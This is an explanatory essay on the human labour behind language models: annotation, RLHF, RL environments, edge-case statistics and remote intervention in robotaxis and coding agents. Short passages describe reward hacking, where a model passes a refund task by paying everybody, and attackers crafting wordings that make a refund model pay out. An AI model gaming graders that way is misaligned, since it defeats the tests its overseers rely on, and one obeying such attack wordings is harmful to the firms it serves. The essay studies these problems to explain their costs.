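# Human annotation labour and edge cases in the deployment of language models

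## What do human annotators do for language models, and what is an edge case?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. This training alone does not make it a good assistant, because a question on the internet may be followed by many things other than an answer. Developers therefore pay people to write sample answers, judge the model's answers and build tasks for it to practise on. Annotation is human work that provides a signal for training or testing a model, and the people who do it are called annotators or labellers.

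Some investors and researchers doubt that this arrangement can keep growing. Companies are using models in ever more varied workplaces, where situations arise that the models' training hardly covered. If every such situation needs a person paid by the hour, wages could eventually stop developers from extending their present methods. Whether this happens depends largely on the form of the human work, because an hour of some forms achieves much more than an hour of others.

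### What the people produce

Suppose a firm sells yearly software subscriptions and gives no refunds after day 30. One customer has negotiated a clause that extends the refund period by a day for each day the service fails. The service fails for five days, and the customer asks for a refund on day 33. The firm should give it, because the period now runs to day 35. A model that has learned only the usual policy will refuse.

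An annotator can deal with this by writing a demonstration. She reads the contract, checks the outage record and writes the whole reply, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that demonstrations carry a lot of information but take more effort and expertise to collect, and that the expert's talent limits their quality.

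Judging is usually easier than writing. In a comparison, the model drafts several replies to the customer (a flat refusal, say, a refund with no reason, and a refund that cites the clause) and the annotator only ranks them. Comparisons are the usual raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. People give feedback on the model's outputs, the developer fits a reward model to that feedback, and the language model then practises against the reward model. A reward model is a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. It gives each reply to a prompt x a score r, and for a pair in which the annotator ranked reply A above reply B, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

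−log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the refund that cites the clause scores 2 points above the refusal, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 88 percent. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Once the predictions are good enough, the reward model can score thousands of new replies from the language model without anyone having to read them.

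With a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, the human effort comes earlier, when an expert writes the criteria. In the refund example, the expert might require the reply to find the clause, count five days of outage, arrive at day 35, grant the refund and promise nothing further. A person or another model can then grade any number of replies against the list.

Much recent work goes into RL environments, simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe a task as a prompt and a grader, which is the test, rubric or judging model that scores an attempt. A refund environment would contain a copy of the firm's help desk, with contracts, an outage log and a payment tool. The grader could be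 a short program that checks the payment ledger for a refund of the right amount. Engineers call this kind of score a verifiable reward because a program can compute it without human judgement.

Building these tasks takes careful work. A model that pays everybody would pass the refund task, so the builder needs a second version in which the customer writes on day 36 and the right answer is no. Exploiting such a shortcut is known as reward hacking, and one founder told Barber and Denain that preventing it takes "many many iterations". Another said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes, so a task stops being useful once the model has mastered it. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, and one suggested moving on to harder tasks at around 70 percent.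 A developer may therefore need a steady supply of new tasks even if no new kind of case appears.

Developers keep some tasks out of training and use them as a test set, to check whether the model can handle this sort of clause in a contract it has not trained on. A test task takes much the same labour as a training task.

After release, a person may still have to take over, as when the deployed system passes the refund request to an employee, who reads the contract and decides. In *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, Casado and Bornstein (2020), writing as investors in AI start-ups, count both this work and data labelling as costs that lower AI companies' profit margins. Unless the firm turns the employee's decision into a rule or a training example, someone must do the same work for the next customer with the same clause. "Human intervention" means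 any point in training, testing or live use at which a person must correct, decide or take over.

### The example of InstructGPT

Developers publish little about how much of this work they buy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting preference data is among the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data. An older paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gives an unusually full account of how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

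OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. The demonstrations used for training covered 12,725 prompts, 11,295 of them from labellers and the rest from customers. The labellers did less writing than these totals imply, because the researchers made several training examples from some of their instructions by reshuffling the sample answers. The comparisons covered 33,207 prompts, each with four to nine answers to rank. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the labellers' rankings imply between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. For the last stage, practice against the reward model, OpenAI used 31,144 further prompts with no human labels.

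This modest amount of labour had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 percent of the time. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the data and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost to train. They still saved money by having only one contractor label most comparisons.

OpenAI hired a separate set of labellers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. The researchers also divided the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 72.4 percent accuracy for labellers whose judgements were in the training data and 69.6 percent for the group left out. Training labellers agreed with each other only about 73 percent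 of the time, so there was little room for higher accuracy.

It is harder to say whether this carried over to other kinds of instruction, which matters more for the cost of annotation. More than 96 percent of the data was in English, and little of it was code. The team did not measure how well InstructGPT handled other languages or code, but picked prompts to illustrate its behaviour. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. InstructGPT also answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3 did, but the team reported that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. It did badly on questions with false premises, another rare category. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues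 suspected that the training set held too few such questions, and believed that deliberately looking for these failures could greatly reduce them.

So InstructGPT handled one kind of rare instruction at least some of the time and failed on another, and its developers could not have predicted which from rarity alone. They recognised that this mattered because, they wrote, it would be "prohibitively expensive" for humans to supervise every task a model performs.

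### Edge cases, failures and cases that need a person

An edge case is an input or situation so rare in the training data that the model handles it unreliably. The long tail consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of use. For example, the outage clause is rare, but many contracts have something unusual in them.

A new kind of case does not necessarily make a model fail, and a failure does not necessarily require a person to deal with it, though arguments about annotation labour tend to assume both. The French story was close to a new kind of case for InstructGPT, and the model managed it. Models can also fail on common cases. InstructGPT gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and its makers suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, so the human work had probably helped to create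 the fault.

Not every failure requires an annotator. The refund model may do well once the developer gives it the text of the contract, or trains it on automatically generated contracts with a program checking the dates. Conversely, a firm may want a manager to approve every refund above a certain sum, however reliable the model has become. Casado and Bornstein expected people to stay involved because of concerns about safety, fairness and trust.

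The number of kinds of case depends on how finely they are sorted. "Refund requests" could be one kind, or each unusual clause could be its own. Finer sorting raises the count without adding any work, so a count of new cases means little unless the sorting stays the same from year to year.

### The claim and the labour formula

The claim is that more varied deployment brings more kinds of cases that need people, and because people are expensive, development by present methods stops scaling. Casado and Bornstein made the business version of this argument, attributing the problem to the long tail of what users want. They stopped short of the full conclusion, however, because they thought the need for human intervention would probably decline as models improved, without disappearing.

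*Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the full chain. It warns that more advanced systems may need more complex data, that such data may become prohibitively expensive, and that qualified annotators may run short. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes a related argument. Patel observes that laboratories are trying to "bake in" skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and that a supply chain of companies builds the training environments. He argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this effort pointless, or they will not, in which case human-level AI is not close. Patel is writing about timing rather than cost, but if he is right that models cannot yet learn on the job, the link between new cases and human work looks stronger.

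Casper and colleagues' survey describes three problems with human feedback in RLHF. Developers have limited budgets, so they must trade the quality of feedback against its cost. The situations a model meets in use can always differ from those in training. People also judge difficult work poorly, even when they have time. In one study the survey cites, evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Casper and colleagues class all three problems as fundamental, meaning that better practice within RLHF can ease them but cannot remove them. However, the survey is mainly about whether RLHF makes systems safe, and a method can fall short on safety and still be affordable.

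A simple product makes the claim something one can estimate:

Annual cost = N × f × (1 − a) × h × w

| Term | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| N | New kinds of case in a year | Contracts with an outage clause add one |
| f | Share of those kinds that the model fails | The model wrongly refuses, so this kind is among the failures |
| a | Share of the failures that developers fix without people | A program that generates contracts and checks dates might fix this one |
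| h | Hours of human work for each kind that remains | Reading the contract, building tasks, testing the grader |
| w | Hourly cost of that work | Pay for someone who understands contracts, plus any agency's margin |

h has to include all the hours people spend on that kind of case within the year, including time spent replacing worn-out tasks and handling repeated takeovers. The formula excludes approvals that a firm would demand even if the model never failed, which are a running cost for the firm that uses the model.

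An example with invented figures shows how changes in these terms can offset each other. There are 100,000 new kinds of case, and the model fails on 20 percent of them. Half the failures are fixed without people, and each of the rest takes 10 hours of work at $50 an hour, so people handle 10,000 kinds at a cost of $5 million. If the number of new kinds of case grows tenfold while the failure rate falls to 10 percent and the share fixed without people rises to 90 percent, people still handle 10,000 kinds and the cost is still $5 million. If the share fixed without people had stayed at half, the cost would have been $25 million.

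The claim therefore holds only if the whole product, not just N, grows faster than what developers can pay and keeps doing so until it exceeds that amount. A fall in f or a rise in a may not refute the claim, because the terms are unlikely to change independently. Developers will probably automate the easy failures first, leaving people with slow ones that need more expensive experts. If the remaining 10,000 kinds in the tenfold case took 40 hours each at $100 an hour, the bill would be $40 million, eight times the original, even though no more cases would reach a person than before.

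## Why might the number of edge cases grow as models are used more widely?

In the labour formula, N is the number of new kinds of case that appear each year. Casado and Bornstein argue that AI companies face a constant supply of them. The mathematics of rare events supports this, but it also suggests that new kinds usually appear more slowly than use grows. The size of this difference greatly affects the cost, but nobody seems to have measured it for language models.

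### The long-tail argument

Many AI products accept any text or image, so users can ask them for almost anything. Casado and Bornstein (2020), in *Taming the Tail*, call a distribution long-tailed if an example picked at random has at least an even chance of being a rare one. They illustrate this with internet searches, where about 70 percent of search terms get fewer than 100 searches a month each. That is a share of terms rather than of searches, so most people could still be typing the same few terms. In the products they had looked at, as much as 40 to 50 percent of the intended functionality could lie in the long tail.

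They then argue that each new customer brings data the developer has never seen. Two car manufacturers may both want software that spots defects, but need quite different training data because their cameras sit in different places on the assembly line. One founder's company starts every contract with a period of data collection and training, whose length is hard to predict.

The amount of repeated work depends on how much customers have in common. A music streaming company needed a separate playlist model for each country. But engineers at Cloudflare, which protects websites, sorted hundreds of types of bots (automated visitors) into six or seven categories, and one model per category works across all the sites.

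Data for rare cases also costs more and improves the product less. Casado and Bornstein estimate that developers may at some point need ten times as much data to make a product seem twice as good. If that ratio stays the same, an eightfold improvement takes three doublings, and so a thousand times as much data. This relationship is a power law, although they call it exponential. Under exponential growth, each doubling of quality would need a larger multiple of data than the last.

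*The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019) describes how Arun Chaganty, of the start-up Eloquent Labs, studied a customer-support chatbot. The first 20 percent of the data-gathering effort covered about 20 percent of what customers asked. Coverage then levelled off near 40 percent, however much data the company added, because customers asked so many of the questions only once. The post gives "Where is my package?" as an example of a common question, and a customer asking after "that thing" due to arrive on the doorstep as an example of a one-off.

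When two customers ask the same question in different words, an earlier chatbot could easily treat the second as a new case, while a current language model would probably recognise that they mean the same thing. Some of the long tail of edge cases that troubled companies at the time therefore came from differences in phrasing. Better models have probably dealt with much of that part, but a question about an unusual contract clause is still an edge case however the customer phrases it.

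Many of these figures come from the investors' private dealings with start-ups, so outsiders cannot check them. Casado, Bornstein and Lauten also wrote before ChatGPT was released, and mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns a task from labelled examples. In August 2020 Casado and Bornstein noted that engineers hoped pre-trained models such as GPT-3 would reduce the training needed for each customer, but few companies were using such models heavily.

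Casado later became more optimistic. Casado and Wang (2023), in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, still describe the tail as expensive. In their hypothetical example, a cherry-picking robot costs $20 million to build with 80 percent accuracy, $200 million with 90 percent and $1 billion with 95 percent. They think generative AI avoids much of this expense because stories and companionship have no single right answer, and because programmers correct the model's code as they go. Rare cases still occur, but the user deals with them at no expense to the developer. This is less reassuring when a firm gives a model a whole job, such as deciding refunds, and nobody checks each answer.

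### How quickly new kinds appear

Suppose someone lists every kind of case from the most common to the rarest. Zipf's law, named after a linguist who studied word frequencies, describes how quickly the frequencies fall:

z(r) = z_max · r^(−α)

Here z(r) is the frequency of the kind at rank r, z_max is the frequency of the most common kind, and α determines how steeply frequency falls with rank. The hundredth kind is 100 times rarer than the first if α is 1, and about 2,200 times rarer if α is 1.67. Researchers have found the same pattern in city sizes, incomes and citations of scientific papers.

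Heaps' law describes how many distinct kinds have appeared after n uses:

D(n) = K · n^β

K is a constant that depends on the system and on how finely one sorts the cases. The exponent β is normally below 1, so the number of kinds keeps growing but less than proportionally. For example, K might be 10 and β might be 0.6:

| Uses so far | Kinds met so far | Chance that the next use is a new kind |
|---|---|---|
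| 1 billion | 2.5 million | 0.15 percent |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 0.06 percent |
| 100 billion | 40 million | 0.024 percent |

The last column uses the Good–Turing estimate, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases seen so far. If a help desk has logged 10,000 requests and 300 kinds have come up only once, about 3 percent of the next requests will be of a new kind. A company can calculate this chance from its own records without assuming Heaps' law. When Heaps' law does hold, the kinds seen once are about a fraction β of all the kinds seen, which gives the figures in the table.

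N is the number of kinds that are new in a given year, so it can fall while the total rises. If a product had a steady billion uses a year, 2.5 million kinds would appear in its first year, 1.3 million new ones in its second and only about 600,000 in its tenth. N can grow only if yearly use grows. If total use rose tenfold every year, N would grow exponentially, from 7.5 million one year to about 30 million the next, although the number of kinds would still grow more slowly than use.

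In this example, use grows tenfold while the number of new kinds of case grows fourfold, so the cost per use would fall unless the average new kind became at least 2.5 times as expensive to deal with. This is possible, because Casado and Bornstein report that each new edge case costs more than the last. But the claim that annotation limits scaling would then depend on rising costs per case at least as much as on the number of cases.

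A different β would change this result. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), which applies Heaps' law to food ingredients, gives a typical range of 0.4 to 0.6, but that range comes from counts of words, and β can differ for other things. In *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010) found that β is about 1/α when α, the exponent in Zipf's law, is above 1. When α is below 1, the number of kinds grows almost in proportion to use. They tested their results on 35 data sets, including the words of *Moby Dick* and confirmed cases of influenza. In 34 of them, a more exact formula that allows for the size of the data set did better than the simple rule.

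Lü and colleagues note that α is often close to 1 in real systems. When α equals 1, their formula is D · ln D = n, which gives about 56 million kinds after a billion uses and about 500 million after ten billion. The number of kinds would then grow nearly ninefold when use grew tenfold, so the cost per use would barely fall.

Common requests may not be enough to tell whether the number of edge cases will keep growing. According to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018), Heaps' law does not follow from Zipf's law in general, and the link between them holds only for rare items in long records. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) describes how new words become scarcer in very long texts. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts of up to about a billion words, in which the growth exponent never rose with length and levelled off in the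 largest texts. Customers' unusual situations may not become scarcer in the same way, because they are combinations of many things.

### Combinations and long tasks

Refund requests differ in the customer's country, the type of contract, the payment method and other features. Ten features with five possible values each give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. An eleventh raises the number to about 49 million. The number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of features, and a firm adds features whenever it connects its model to another database or tool.

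Most combinations need no special attention. A model that can handle refunds in Portugal and refunds to a credit card can usually handle a Portuguese customer with a credit card. Problems arise when features interact, as when an outage clause conflicts with a national deadline. If every failure came from a clash between two features, the developer would have only 1,125 pairs of values to check, or 15,000 triples if failures needed three. The developer would need to consider the millions of full combinations only if many features interacted at once.

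Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete about 37 percent of tasks with 100 steps and 13 percent of tasks with 200. This mainly raises f, the share of kinds of task that the model fails, since a longer task need not be a new kind. Small improvements per step also compound, so a model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time would complete about 90 percent of the 100-step tasks.

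The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, a preprint mostly by independent researchers, dispute this for the text that models write. They argue that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, depend on distant context, and that the rest become nearly certain. With k risky tokens out of n, the chance of a correct answer is

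(1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on risky tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. With a 1 percent error rate on every token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would almost never be free of errors. If only 50 tokens carry that risk and the others are safe, the chance is about 60 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability remains hard to achieve when longer tasks contain more difficult decisions, as work by AI agents often does.

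Data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also suggest that failures do not compound so simply. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports results from November 2025 for tasks that companies sent to Claude through the API, the interface for building a model into other software. Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45 percent of those that would take more than five hours. If each hour carried the same risk, a model that completed 60 percent of one-hour tasks would complete only about 8 percent of five-hour ones. Anthropic estimated that in ordinary chats, where users can correct Claude along the way, the success rate would stay above half until tasks reached about 19 hours. These figures may be too high, because Claude judged success from the transcripts and people probably give it long tasks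 that they expect it to manage.

The number of edge cases that could occur can grow exponentially with complexity, even while the number that have occurred grows less than proportionally with the volume of requests. A product with ten five-valued features has 9.8 million possible combinations at launch. After 1,000 requests, at most 1,000 of them have occurred, and probably far fewer, because the common ones repeat.

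The effect also depends on the kind of growth. A firm that handles more refunds of the same sort meets fewer surprises per request as it moves along the same curve. If it starts using the model for payroll as well, K or β may rise, and the old curve no longer predicts how many new kinds will appear. So the claim is more plausible for developers who keep entering new fields than for those who sell more of the same service.

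### Changing software, changing users and attacks

Even a deployment that never expands can produce new edge cases, because its surroundings change. Arbuzov and colleagues define a deployment by its inputs, data formats, users, sources of information and policies over a set period. A large enough change in any of these can alter which failures are possible. In the refund example, if the firm replaced its payment tool or rewrote its refund policy, answers that used to be right would become wrong.

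Casado and Lauten similarly argue that training data goes out of date as streets and attitudes change, and that the work of keeping it fresh grows with the amount of data. Suppose a developer has dealt with 10 million kinds of case, and each year one in ten changes enough to need new work. That would add a million cases a year even if use did not grow.

Users' behaviour also changes, partly because the models change. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied ChatGPT chat records and found that users soon settled into a few ways of phrasing their requests, but began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Better models may also lead people to ask for things they would not have bothered to try before. The recipe study describes Tria and colleagues' general theory of this kind, in which each new item widens the range of items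 that can plausibly come next, which produces Heaps' law.

Attackers add cases deliberately. In ordinary use, a weakness that shows up once in a billion requests does little harm, but someone who finds a wording that makes the refund model pay everybody can use it all day and post it online. Once the developer fixes it, attackers will look for another. The number of such cases depends on how much effort attackers make, so past records are a poor guide to how many will appear. The Good–Turing estimate does not help either, because it assumes that the next request comes from the same mix as the earlier ones.

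### How varied is real use?

Zhu and colleagues studied records from WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Their main analysis covers 59,017 chat sessions by 2,032 regular users. They used a version of the data that separates what a user asks for from how the user phrases it. A program then compared each opening request with the user's earlier ones and counted it as a new type if it was different enough.

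Users made new types of request at a nearly constant rate of about 0.645 per session, and the average user had asked for about 14 types after 20 sessions. The number of ways they phrased requests grew only logarithmically, and the average user had settled on between two and four within about five sessions. The result held when the researchers used a stricter or looser test for what counted as a new type.

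A straight line corresponds to a β of about 1, but only for one person over a limited number of sessions. Something new to one user may be routine for another, so β across all users could be much lower. The count also leaves out material that users paste in, such as an article they want summarised. In the refund example, the outage clause would be in the pasted contract, so this method would not count it.

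Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service, made up 23 percent of use in August 2025 and 24 percent in November. Their share had dropped to 19 percent by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also describes use as having diversified. Business use through the API, however, became more concentrated between August and November 2025, perhaps because firms that automate a job then run it many times.

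Comparisons between countries also suggest that use becomes more varied as adoption grows. In 2025 Anthropic found that people in high-adoption countries used Claude for a broader range of work, including education and science. Coding made up over half of use in India, where adoption was low, compared with about a third worldwide.

These figures measure how much of the use is common, not how many rare kinds of use there are. The share of use taken by the top ten tasks could fall, and that of the next hundred rise, without any new kind appearing. Anthropic also sorts conversations using O*NET, a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and this method cannot reveal tasks that are not on the list. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces a new classifier for what each conversation produces and gives separate results for different products. These changes add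 detail but may make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Has anyone measured β for language models?

There seems to be no published value of β for the use of language models. A value for failures would matter even more for annotation, and it is more clearly missing. In May 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues reported that no one had published the curve needed to estimate it for any catalogue of language-model errors. This curve would show how many distinct types of failure appear as the number of recorded failures grows.

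Arbuzov and colleagues suspect that the number of failure categories within a fixed deployment grows much more slowly than Heaps' law implies, because existing catalogues sort about 10,000 to 300,000 failures into only 8 to 20 categories. They therefore assume logarithmic growth, with an upper limit for each deployment. On their more cautious estimate, ten times as many failures would add about four categories. Under Heaps' law with an exponent β of 0.6, the number of categories would quadruple.

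This difference may come largely from the labels. In one example from Arbuzov and colleagues, two types of error account for 86 percent of failures on a set of programming problems. One of them, AssertionError, usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer in such tests, so it can cover hundreds of unrelated mistakes, each of which might need its own training examples. The researchers acknowledge that the categories depend on how finely one sorts the errors, and that their estimate comes from single points rather than a fitted curve. They have not tested the idea on AI agents or long scientific work, where the number of categories may grow faster.

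The value of β can depend heavily on how items are sorted. *Sekai2* (2026) reports 67,358 distinct words among about 39 million in a collection of video descriptions, with a β of about 0.43. But 99.86 percent of roughly 650,000 short descriptions in the collection were unique, so counting whole descriptions instead of words would give a β close to 1.

The useful unit for the labour formula is a kind of failure that needs its own fix. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest, as a rough planning figure, that about 50 fixes would deal with most failures in many fixed deployments. They also argue that no finite set of fixes can cover every possible use. Developers would have to make 50,000 fixes if 1,000 deployments each needed 50 different ones, but only 50 if all the deployments shared the same problems.

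## Have people had to step in more often as deployments grew?

The few published figures suggest that people step in less often per mile or per session than they used to. The total number of interventions may still have risen, because use has grown quickly. Staff numbers can change at a different rate, because they also depend on how long each intervention takes. If a fleet of cars drives ten times as far and needs help half as often per mile, people answer five times as many requests. If each answer takes half as long, the total work is only two and a half times as much.

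The claim about annotation labour concerns the total amount of work, but companies mostly publish rates, if they publish anything. Driverless cars have the longest record.

### Remote help for driverless cars

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise had 400 cars and 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, according to the article, which is quoted on the Nexa mailing list (2023). The company had just halted its driverless service after a series of failures.

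Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reproduces a CNBC follow-up in which a spokesperson put the rate at one session every four to five miles. Vogt explained that a car often opened a session before it was clear that it would need help, so many sessions ended before anyone looked. Others were confirmations that took seconds, and some took longer because a worker had to guide the car through a tricky situation.

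These figures imply short sessions, of 24 seconds to a minute, if cars average 12 miles an hour in city traffic. At that speed, a car takes 20 to 25 minutes to cover four to five miles, and the sessions take up 2 to 4 percent of that time.

Cruise also told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. With 2 to 4 percent of cars in a session at any moment, a group that size would take up 30 to 80 percent of one assistant's time on average, leaving some slack for busy periods. The New York Times figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is more than 20 times as high because it covers the whole operations staff, presumably on every shift. Most of the labour behind these cars was therefore not remote assistance.

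Vogt added, in a comment quoted by Gizmodo, that the rate was already too low for there to be a "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". A company may keep people involved because they are cheap and useful, even if its engineers could reduce the need for them.

More recently, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. They supported 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

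| | Cruise, late 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 400 | 3,000 |
| Remote assistants on duty | 20 to 27, if the ratio below applied to all 400 cars | About 70 |
| Vehicles per assistant on duty | 15 to 20 | About 43 |
| Distance between requests for help | 4 to 5 miles | Not disclosed |

Waymo's fleet was 7.5 times as large as Cruise's had been, but it needed only about three times as many assistants. The comparison is rough because the two companies had different technology, and Cruise's ratio may cover only cars on the road, while Waymo's fleet includes cars that were parked or charging.

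Waymo would need about 300 agents to keep 70 on duty at all times, because filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. That is before allowing for holidays and training. At 400,000 rides a week, this is still less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride.

In early 2026, seven companies answered US senator Edward Markey's questions about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's specialists can advise its driverless trucks, for instance about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer them. If no specialist replies, the truck should pull over safely by itself.

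Waymo gave a similar account in its reply to Markey. Its agents answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the driving system can reject the agents' advice. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

Waymo also told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that the cars resolved most of their requests before an agent answered. It withheld the rate as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far Waymo's rate fell, or whether it fell because of better driving, easier roads or a change in when the cars request help.

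The people who step in can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

### Sharing staff between machines

SparkAI, a New York start-up founded in 2020, sold live human help to companies that made tractors and warehouse robots. When an autonomous tractor could not identify something in its path with enough confidence, its software sent pictures to SparkAI. Several trained workers examined them at once and sent back an answer, such as "dust" or "log", which the tractor used to decide what to do. Crowe (2023), in *John Deere acquires SparkAI's human-in-the-loop tech*, reports that the exchange took seconds and happened thousands of times a day. John Deere had been a customer for a few years before it bought the company.

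SparkAI's founder, Michael Kohen, explained in an interview with Joshi in *The Long Tail of AI* why customers would pay for help from remote workers. A tractor that stopped in a large field could lose an hour or two while the farmer drove out to it. He also described a robot that unpacked mixed boxes and did well 99.5 percent of the time. If each box takes three seconds, and one in 200 stops the robot for five minutes until somebody walks over, the robot spends a third of its time waiting. If a remote worker can solve the problem in ten seconds, it spends less than 2 percent of its time waiting.

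The difficulty is that someone has to pay the workers even when no machine needs them. SparkAI's software queued requests according to how long each customer could wait, and sent them to whichever suitable worker would be free in time. Sharing workers between many machines also reduces the spare capacity needed. A rule of thumb from the mathematics of queues is

staff needed ≈ R + 2√R

where R is the average number of requests in progress at once. If R is 4, the company needs about 8 people, half of whom are idle on average. If R is 100, it needs about 120. The work has grown 25 times and the staff only 15 times, even though each request takes as long as before. This assumes that requests arrive independently, so a dust storm that stops every tractor in a region could still overwhelm the staff.

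SparkAI's customers could also use the exceptions as training data, but Kohen warned that a model often learns little from one example. One cloud of dust looks different from the next, so the developer may have to build a separate model to detect dust. Many of the exceptions he described were ordinary things that looked odd to a machine because of the light or the weather.

Willy Pell, who led autonomy work at a John Deere subsidiary, expected to use the data to automate "chunks of human intervention" and then move on to the next area of growth. Under this plan, the workers would keep moving to new problems, and their number would depend on whether the company automated old exceptions faster than it found new ones. Neither man gave figures for this.

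### Interruptions and questions in coding agents

AI agents are models with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on nearly a million individual tool uses by customers who build on Anthropic's models, and on records of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researchers could follow whole sessions only in the Claude Code records. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

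A session consists of turns, each of which runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. On its own, this looks like evidence that people have to step in more as they use agents more.

However, experienced users were more likely to give up another kind of intervention, which is approving each action before Claude Code takes it. Approval is required by default, but users with fewer than 50 sessions switched it off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40 percent. Suppose 100 turns contain five actions each. Someone who approves every action and interrupts 5 turns steps in 505 times, while someone who approves nothing and interrupts 9 turns steps in 9 times. The second person interrupts nearly twice as often but steps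 in far less overall.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 percent of these stops Claude offered a choice between approaches, in 12 percent it lacked a password or other access, and in 11 percent it asked for approval. Many of the stops therefore had little to do with failure, and even a perfect model would need some of these answers, because the decision or the password belongs to the user.

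The reasons for interruptions also varied. In about a third of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The intervention rate is therefore not a direct estimate of f, the share of kinds of case that a model fails.

Anthropic also tracked its own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest category of tasks doubled. This is the clearest evidence in the study that people can intervene less while getting better results, but it comes from a single company whose employees know the product unusually well.

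A 64 percent increase in sessions would cancel out a fall of this size, and use outside Anthropic has grown faster than that. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic later reported that users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The total number of interventions has therefore probably risen, even if the rate has fallen everywhere as it did inside Anthropic.

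Most of this extra work falls on users or their employers, so Anthropic does not pay for it.

### Better models on longer tasks

OpenAI's researchers also step in often when they use agents for substantial work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how long each task would take a person and counts how often someone had to intervene. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Success rates rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July, and researchers gave the agents longer and more demanding tasks.

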